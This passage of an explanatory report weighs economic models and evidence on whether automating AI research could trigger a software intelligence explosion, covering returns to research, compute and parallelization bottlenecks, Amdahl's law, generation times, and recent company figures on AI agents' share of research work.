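In Tadepalli's task-based model, progress keeps accelerating only if both efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do rise fast enough. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the labour that AI supplies, counted in researchers, and *a* the share of tasks that AI can do. As long as *a* is no higher than X/(L + X), research input is

R = [a^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

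where σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If *a* is higher than that, people help with some of the automated tasks, and research input is L + X. The table shows how many times larger research input becomes than with people alone when σ is 0.61, as before.

| AI labour, compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
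| 10,000 times as much | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, multiplying AI labour by 100 raises research input by 8%. Even full automation cannot raise research input above 101 if AI labour stays at 100 times human labour.

In the model, both AI labour and the share of automated tasks rise with the level of AI technology, A. AI labour grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With computers and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

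r_E = λη/β > 1

and

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency return, r_E, is r applied to inference efficiency. Tasks that only humans can do put a ceiling on research input, and the capability return, r_C, is the number of times that ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

To estimate r_C, Tadepalli needed to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated 378 categories of its research and development work, but it published only totals. Tadepalli therefore used the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures it on software and research tasks. The calculation has four steps:

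1. **Growth of the time horizon.** It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 a year.
2. **The part due to software.** About 46% of this growth came from better algorithms, and the rest came from training with more computing power.
3. **Conversion into tasks.** Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
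4. **Comparison with research input.** Dividing the resulting growth rate by the growth of staff, and by 1−σ, gives an r_C of 3.45.

That is well above 1, but the evidence is thin. The conversion in the third step relies on 15 tasks that took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. r_C would be about 1.4 if Tadepalli had also included tasks of one to four hours, or if σ were zero, meaning that no task could substitute for another. With both changes, it would be about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clearer goals and easier scoring than most research, so a model's time horizon on them may overstate what it can do in a laboratory.

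Faster growth in time horizons would not help if efficiency were the obstacle. Chan and colleagues estimate that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. That rate would raise r_C to about 5 but leave r_E at 1.07.

### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with random values for six inputs, such as efficiency growth and the number of staff. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

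The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion when each input varies over a range chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The figure also depends on the model being right. The model assumes that AI never automates every research task, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

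The simulations are more useful for showing what researchers need to measure. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

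Tadepalli's value for efficiency growth, 0.92 a year, is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column shows the r_E that each estimate would give on its own.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | r_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to run a model that reaches a set score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train a language model, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
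| Computation needed to train an image-recognition model | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| The part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on the scale of computing | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Whether r_E is above or below 1 depends on how the four estimates are weighted. It would be 0.92 if all four counted equally and 1.26 without the last one, so it matters a lot why that estimate is so low.

### Gains that depended on growing compute

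The second row comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared about 230 models released over more than a decade. The trend across those models implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced that gain.

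The researchers first took a small modern language model and removed or replaced its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had each raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an older type of model called an LSTM, but it was actually 7.9 times as efficient.

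Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of model at different sizes. The modern type, the transformer, gained a larger advantage as computing power increased. The older type, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for the computing budgets typical of 2017.

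By extending these trends to 2023 budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency. Almost all of it came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The remaining improvements made training only about 2.6 times as efficient over 11 years, which corresponds to the 0.09 a year in Tadepalli's table. The 2023 figures are extrapolations, because their largest transformer had just 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

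For example, suppose companies had adopted the transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing afterwards. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept increasing. Researchers would have measured steady progress in algorithms if they compared new models with an LSTM, but none if they compared them with the first transformers. If computing power stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too. Chan and colleagues therefore expect estimates from the past decade to overstate r for a software intelligence explosion.

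Still, 0.09 a year is too low for progress with fixed computing power. It leaves out the entire benefit of the transformer, although a company with a constant 2017 budget would have gained about 77-fold by switching to it. Spread over 11 years, that gain is about 0.4 a year, which would make r_E about 0.46. This figure is rough because it combines a gain from one period with staff growth from another. It suggests that the correction for growing compute could be large enough to bring r below 1, but not as low as 0.10.

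### Counting researchers

Errors in measuring research input matter just as much, because r is a ratio. The number of authors is an imperfect proxy for labour, since some authors write one paper while others work full time for years, and companies don't publish all their research. These problems wouldn't affect r if they stayed the same over time, because the calculation uses only the growth rate of research input.

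Deciding whose work to count is harder. Language models use ideas from computer vision. The chess program Stockfish became much stronger in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, but the number of Stockfish tests leaves out the earlier neural network research for other purposes that made this possible. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure of a new field usually grows faster than a broad one, because it starts from a smaller base. A narrow measure therefore tends to give a lower r.

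The estimate of r_E depends heavily on how research input is measured. According to Tadepalli's sources, staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, but research and engineering staff across the sector have grown only about 23% a year. Using the second figure would raise r_E from 1.07 to about 4.4. Including computing power for experiments in research input would instead lower it to 0.8. The simulations cover 0.8 but not 4.4, so they probably understate the uncertainty about research input.

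Erdil and colleagues also found a more basic problem. A useful measure of research input should help explain when technology advances faster or slower, but they often found that no available measure did so significantly better than assuming that research input had no effect. The data therefore often can't show which measure of input is right, though this result doesn't imply that research is useless.

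### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Most estimates of r use training efficiency because researchers have more data on it. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, which may grow at a different rate.

Training efficiency and inference efficiency are related through the size of the model. In a well-balanced training run, developers increase model size and data together, so four times the computation trains a model twice as large on twice the data. If a better algorithm makes training four times as efficient, developers can reach the same ability with a model that may be only half the size, and so cost half as much to run. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency improves inference efficiency between twofold and fourfold. On that basis it lowered the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to about 1, then raised it to between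 1 and 2 to account for other ways of making models cheaper to run.

Tadepalli gave half the weight to a direct estimate of inference efficiency, which is closer to what the model requires. This estimate is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score with models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Efficiency rose an estimated 3.2-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The data cover only April 2024 to November 2025 and a small number of models.

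Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. According to Tadepalli's sources, using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training can cut the cost of inference to about a tenth. Some of the fall in prices may therefore have come from growing computing budgets. A company with a fixed computing budget could make this trade only by taking computing power away from other uses.

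The true r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and the extra value of exceptional AI researchers. No study has measured how these upward corrections compare with the downward ones.

### A tenfold acceleration

Chan and colleagues calculated how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast after full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and therefore an r of about 1.39.

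With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^(1.40−1.01), or 1.31, times as fast. The next doubling then takes 76% as long. Nine doublings are enough to make progress more than ten times as fast. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The weak point is the λ of 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes ideas arrive 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work and became more productive in larger groups. Most models, including Tadepalli's, don't allow λ to exceed 1. An average growth rate for each field mainly shows the ratio of λ to β and provides little information about either value separately, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

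The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| λ | β | r | Doublings needed | Improvement in software | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 9 | about 500-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 12 | about 4,000-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 17 | about 130,000-fold | 32 months |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 73 | about 10^22-fold | 11 years |

With the same r and a λ of 0.7, the acceleration takes almost twice as long. It also requires a far larger improvement in software, and r would have to stay at 1.39 throughout. In the last row, which uses Tadepalli's r_E, progress would accelerate, but software would almost certainly reach its limits before progress was ten times as fast.

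The calculation could also overestimate the time needed, because it starts from today's pace. Full automation would probably bring a sudden increase in research labour before the feedback loop had any effect. If this increase made progress eight times as fast, the 32 months would shrink to four, and by the end progress would be 80 times as fast as today.

### How far software could improve

Forethought's August paper tried to forecast the sudden increase in the speed of progress and the point at which progress would run out. It assumed that once AI could automate all AI research, 30 AI researchers of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, would replace each human researcher. It used surveys of AI researchers and a simple growth model to estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8.

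To estimate the limit, Forethought compared AI with the human brain. It assumed that developers would use about 10^28 calculations to train the first such system. A person's lifetime learning takes roughly 10^24, so training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before matching human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought put this gap between 100-fold and a million-fold. It then guessed how much more efficiently machines could learn than people do.

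| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data than a person can take in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on how the brain works | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
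| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains gives a range of about 10^4 to 10^14. Forethought lowered the top figure to 10^10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning gives a total possible improvement of 10^6 to 10^16. If software and computing power both kept growing at recent rates, AI would take 6 to 16 years to improve that much.

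These are guesses about gains that nobody has achieved, and Forethought calls the limit a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest gain it found in the historical data was 100-fold over three years. Its forecast combines this range with the ranges for r and the initial jump:

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
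|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is about the time between GPT-2, an early language model that struggled to write coherently, and ChatGPT. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and software starts with a higher r and further from its limits. These changes raise the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year from 18% to 32%.

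Forethought's forecast depends more on the initial jump in the speed of software progress than on the feedback loop. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress, so software that improved eight times as fast would deliver about four years of overall progress in one year, even if r were exactly 1 and progress did not accelerate further.

The feedback loop adds little in the middle case because r falls as software improves. Forethought assumes that r declines steadily from its starting value to zero when software reaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, and progress then begins to slow. By that point, the loop has made progress only about 10 to 30% faster than it was just after the initial jump.

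The same decline would prevent the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated. Suppose r starts at 1.39, λ is 0.7 and software can improve by a factor of 10^11 before it reaches its limits. Progress would peak at about twice its starting pace, after software had doubled ten times. Nobody knows whether r would decline this steadily. It might stay high until software was close to its limits, which would allow a much larger acceleration, or fall sharply long before then.

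## Limits that more AI researchers do not remove

The calculations of an intelligence explosion so far assume that extra researchers always help. In these calculations, the twentieth doubling of researchers raises the flow of ideas by the same percentage as the first, even if λ is below 1. This assumption could be wrong even if r is above 1. Only so many researchers can usefully work on a problem at once, they need computers to test their ideas, and AI may be unable to speed up some of their tasks. Each round of improvement also takes time.

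### How many researchers can work at once

A company that builds a second factory identical to its first can double its output. But if it hires a second research team to repeat the first team's work, it learns almost nothing new, because two copies of an idea are no more useful than one. Trammell (2026) concludes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

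The idea production function sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.8, it implies that about 800,000 times as many researchers would complete a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell gives the counterexample of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools would help. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let them test many changes at once.

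Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that let more research labour work together productively, including software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research input is then either the research labour available or the most labour that existing tools can support, whichever is smaller.

A small change to the idea production function shows how this affects the condition for an explosion. Suppose the largest useful workforce is proportional to A^π. If π is 1, this ceiling doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, just as the number of AI researchers does. If π is zero, it never rises. When there are more researchers than the ceiling allows, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

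A^(λπ − β)

Progress then accelerates only if π is above β/λ, which equals 1/r. The table uses the earlier example in which λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. It assumes the ceiling applies from the start.

| π | Time for ten doublings | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 years | Accelerates as if there were no ceiling |
| 0.8 | 6.7 years | Accelerates more slowly |
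| 0.625 | 10 years | Continues at a constant rate |
| 0.4 | 19 years | Slows down |
| 0 | 75 years | Slows down sharply |

An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion but no longer enough. In this example r is 1.6, yet progress slows down in the last two rows.

Nobody has measured π. Trammell thinks that in the past these tools usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the tools did. That is weak evidence about what would limit progress with a workforce that could grow a thousandfold within a few years.

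AI research has at least two features that could create a ceiling. Training a model involves long sequences of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More computers let a developer run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten these sequences. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They can't avoid this by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions.

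The best reply is that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies need no training of their own, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-off increase in the number of researchers that can work together. If that limit rose to 1,000 times the starting workforce, software efficiency could double almost ten times before the limit had any effect. AI researchers could also become more capable, which would speed up research without adding more of them. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that we can't tell from past growth rates when it will happen.

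An experiment could measure the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see when extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much improved coordination tools help.

### Computing power for experiments

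AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the supply of computers is fixed. This matters less if researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more, which they might do by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. But if every promising idea needs a large test, a million researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

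Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. (In Tadepalli's model, σ described substitution between tasks.) Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs into one measure of research effort:

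F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is computing power for experiments, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and γ is the weight on computing power. The table shows how much research effort rises when only labour increases, if γ is one half and K and L start out equal.

| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
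| 10,000-fold | 2,550-fold | 100-fold | just under 2-fold |
| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 2-fold |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The condition for an explosion with fixed computing power therefore depends on σ:

- **σ above 1:** r must be above 1, as before.
- **σ equal to 1:** (1−γ)r must be above 1. If γ is one half, r must be above 2.
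- **σ below 1:** β must be below zero, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing power. One version of the estimate uses computing power itself as the input, and the other uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, because a test that was large enough for a 2016 model may be too small to be informative about a 2024 model.

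| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion with fixed computing power therefore appears possible under the first method but not under the second.

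A simplified example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of what it was relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Their use per employee has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest models also need 100 times as much computing power as before. Each large experiment is then ten times as expensive relative to wages, but companies still run as many per employee, so σ is zero.

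The larger σ depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated prices. They call their results qualitatively similar in every test, but the first method gives 0.89 in the last row, below the threshold of 1. If that method were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely.

The smaller σ has a weakness too, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in the data, so the second method can't detect a change in that number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing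 power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Developers could get around the limit by learning from smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full size give reliable results, a company can run 1,000 times as many. But this raises the limit only once. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which may be difficult. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older models grew with computing power, so a small test would have underestimated it.

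*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. As a cheaper alternative, companies could ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

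### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instantaneous. The other ten days' work still takes ten days, so the project goes ten times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
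|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does its share of a project very quickly, making it even faster does little to speed up the whole project. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 9.2 times. Making AI another ten times as fast would raise that only to 9.9, whereas extending it to 99% of the work without making it any faster would raise it to 50.

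Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to answer this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The model divides research into tasks and allows a laboratory to move money between them. The parameter θ measures how much slow tasks hold back the rest. When θ is −1, tasks combine as in Amdahl's law.

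The next table shows Jones's results for θ = −1, assuming that machines start out doing half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending.

| Change | Increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25-fold |
| The same, but for only half of those tasks | 1.44-fold |
| Machines take over every task but become no more productive | 2.25-fold |
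| Machines take over a quarter of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 4-fold |
| Machines take over 90% of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 225-fold |

The 225-fold increase is much larger than the tenfold one in the simple example because the laboratory can shift money to the tasks that remain. Human tasks start with two thirds of the budget, so the 10% of them that remain account for one fifteenth of it. When every other task becomes instantaneous and free, research goes 15 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 15. This second gain is possible only if the laboratory can hire enough extra people and they can work in parallel. The laboratory can't get this gain if the remaining work consists of waiting for a medicine to take effect.

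Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. With θ at −1, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over about half of human research tasks to reach that speed. If they took over 80%, they would need to become only about ten times as productive.

These results depend heavily on θ. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates were always negative, with a median of about −1. But they studied how people combine with each other in research teams, not with machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run regressions in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

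Jones expects that very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics or software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work. He expects a smaller gain in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work. AI research has features of both, since researchers write a lot of code but also wait for experiments.

This argument mainly concerns the period before full automation of AI research, while the limits on parallel work and experiments would continue after it.

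The technology itself can also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider software that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, reducing one algorithm's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. An algorithm may also be close to its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easiest to test and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest.

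### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend the argument to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". As the number of AI workers grows, each additional one adds less to output, because the economy is short of the work that AI can't do. If AI does half of all tasks and the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, 1% more AI labour at first raises output by 0.5%. Once AI labour has grown 100-fold, another 1% raises output by only 0.01%.

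Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a more optimistic result in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by including feedback that a model of software alone leaves out. AI workers can produce goods and services, and companies can spend part of the income on more computers. AI workers can also design better chips, so the same money buys more computing power. Both increase the number of AI workers and the computing power available for experiments. If every dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output, growth accelerates.

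They calculated that AI would have to do only 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, for growth to become explosive. At 8%, the long-run growth rate would double. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. That fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that returns to chip research diminish slowly.

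The 13% depends on an assumption that rules out weak links. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the contributions of different tasks, so a large enough increase in one can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does 13% of the work in an economy. Under Cobb–Douglas, 100 times as much AI labour would raise output by about 82%, and further increases would raise it without limit. Under Amdahl's law, even if AI did its 13% instantaneously, output would rise by only 15%.

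Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links matter but reply that AI may keep taking over new tasks. If the share of work that only people can do fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law would rise from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Growth could then keep accelerating if automation advanced fast enough, which is also the condition in Tadepalli's model of research tasks. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the ceiling as permanent, but it means that the speed of automation matters much more than whether AI has reached 13%.

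Even beyond the threshold, growth could take many decades to become very fast. In one illustrative calculation, though, fully automating software research and slightly automating other work leads to infinite output within six years. That calculation leaves out weak links, so it shows how strong the feedback could be and isn't a forecast.

The wider economy can relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments, but more slowly than software improves. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity and capital may limit further growth. They also point out that AI might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, faster software progress would bring in little extra money to buy computers.

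### How long each cycle takes

The equations used so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI system immediately started improving itself. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinitely high.

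In the earlier example with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the continuous equation gave infinite efficiency after 5.3 years. (Ord's r is the exponent 1+λ−β, so in that example it is 1.3 and not 1.6.)

If AI improves in generations of fixed length rather than continuously, its efficiency never becomes infinite. Suppose each generation takes a year and squares the efficiency of the last. Starting from 2, efficiency goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years. This is faster than exponential growth because the percentage gain is larger each year. But efficiency stays finite, because any number of years contains only that many generations, and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds for any fixed generation time, however large the gain in each generation.

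For growth to reach infinity at a finite date, two things have to happen:

1. **The generation times must add up to a finite total.** If they are 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they are 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they also shrink towards zero but not fast enough. Ten generations take 2.9 years and 1,000 take 7.5 years, and the total keeps rising without limit.
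2. **The gains must add up to an infinite total.** They don't have to get larger. Adding the same amount in each generation is enough.

Ord concludes that an infinite result depends mainly on how quickly generation times shrink, not on how much each generation improves. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. In seconds, an AI agent can already rewrite the instructions and tools that guide its work. But these changes account for a small part of what makes AI better at research, and such improvements would probably run out unless the model itself also changed. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips could take decades.

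A minimum generation time does much less to prevent a large acceleration. In the example where the continuous equation reaches infinity after 5.3 years, if software improved only once every three months, at the growth rate from the start of each period, efficiency would rise about 330-fold in 5.3 years and about 3,000-fold in six. The curve would have no asymptote, but a developer could still run thousands of times as many AI researchers as at the start.

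In that example, the gain in each generation keeps growing. Ord considers it quite plausible that each generation would instead improve AI by a fixed percentage. Progress would then accelerate while generation times were falling, and afterwards continue at a fast but constant exponential rate until AI approached a limit on its abilities. He warns that this could still be dangerous. Research that became ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating would produce a decade of progress every year, leaving society much less time to respond.

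Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to identify in advance. If an AI system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing that pattern wouldn't lead to infinity at any finite date. Short-term measurements can't show what will happen later, because growth could slow or generation times could stop falling. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

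### Which limits could prevent an explosion

A limit delays an intelligence explosion if progress still accelerates, but more slowly. It caps an explosion if it eventually stops the acceleration, and prevents one if progress never accelerates much. The same limit can have different effects depending on how quickly developers can relax it.

| Limit | Delays an explosion if | Caps an explosion if | Prevents an explosion if |
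|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | The useful workforce grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers, but fast enough for progress to accelerate | The useful workforce stops growing later on | The useful workforce grows too slowly from the start |
| Computing power for experiments | Companies can add computers quickly | The ceiling on research effort is far above its current level | Extra labour adds little without more experiments, and the supply of computers is fixed |
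| Tasks that resist automation | AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks | Automation stops after AI has taken over most tasks | Automation stops while people still do a large share of the work |
| Time per cycle | Generation times fall slowly | Generation times reach a minimum and each generation adds a fixed percentage | Generation times stay close to their current length and gains per generation don't grow |

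Computing power for experiments is the limit most likely to prevent a software intelligence explosion, because such an explosion by definition happens without more hardware. If σ is close to zero, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would achieve little. But the evidence for such a low σ comes from one method applied to four companies, and even a σ near zero wouldn't rule out a slower explosion in which hardware also improved.

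Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the combined effect of these limits without modelling each one separately. They would measure how much research productivity rises as AI improves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They assume that r is about 1, so research input must at least double each time software efficiency doubles. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers.

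They put the current figure at about 9% and say it has been rising. The estimate is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the figure could fall if one of these limits became more severe.

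## What AI has done to the pace of research so far

AI companies now publish figures on how much code their staff write, how many experiments they run and how much of the work AI systems do. Most of these figures have risen steeply. But output can rise just because more effort goes in, so the increases aren't evidence of better returns without a count of the labour and computing power used.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each group was scored on how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of AI agents closed 97%, but used 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power, so how much AI sped up the research depends on what one counts.

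If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents achieved about four times as much in ten times as many hours, so an agent achieved less than half as much per hour as a person. If each person cost $9,000 for the week, the two groups cost the same, and the agents achieved about four times as much per dollar. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

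The same choice affects research productivity. If S counts only people, everything AI contributes looks like a rise in research productivity. If S includes the work of AI systems, research productivity can fall while progress speeds up.

### More code, more agents and more experiments

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. By the third quarter, it was over 45 times as much, according to the company's October securities filing. Anthropic thought even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

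In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight hours of human labour. In June the agents still did less work than the human staff.

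The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. But OpenAI had more computing power by then, so agents can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't match these measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how quickly the effort is growing. At public prices, the median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October, compared with a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents were also succeeding more often:

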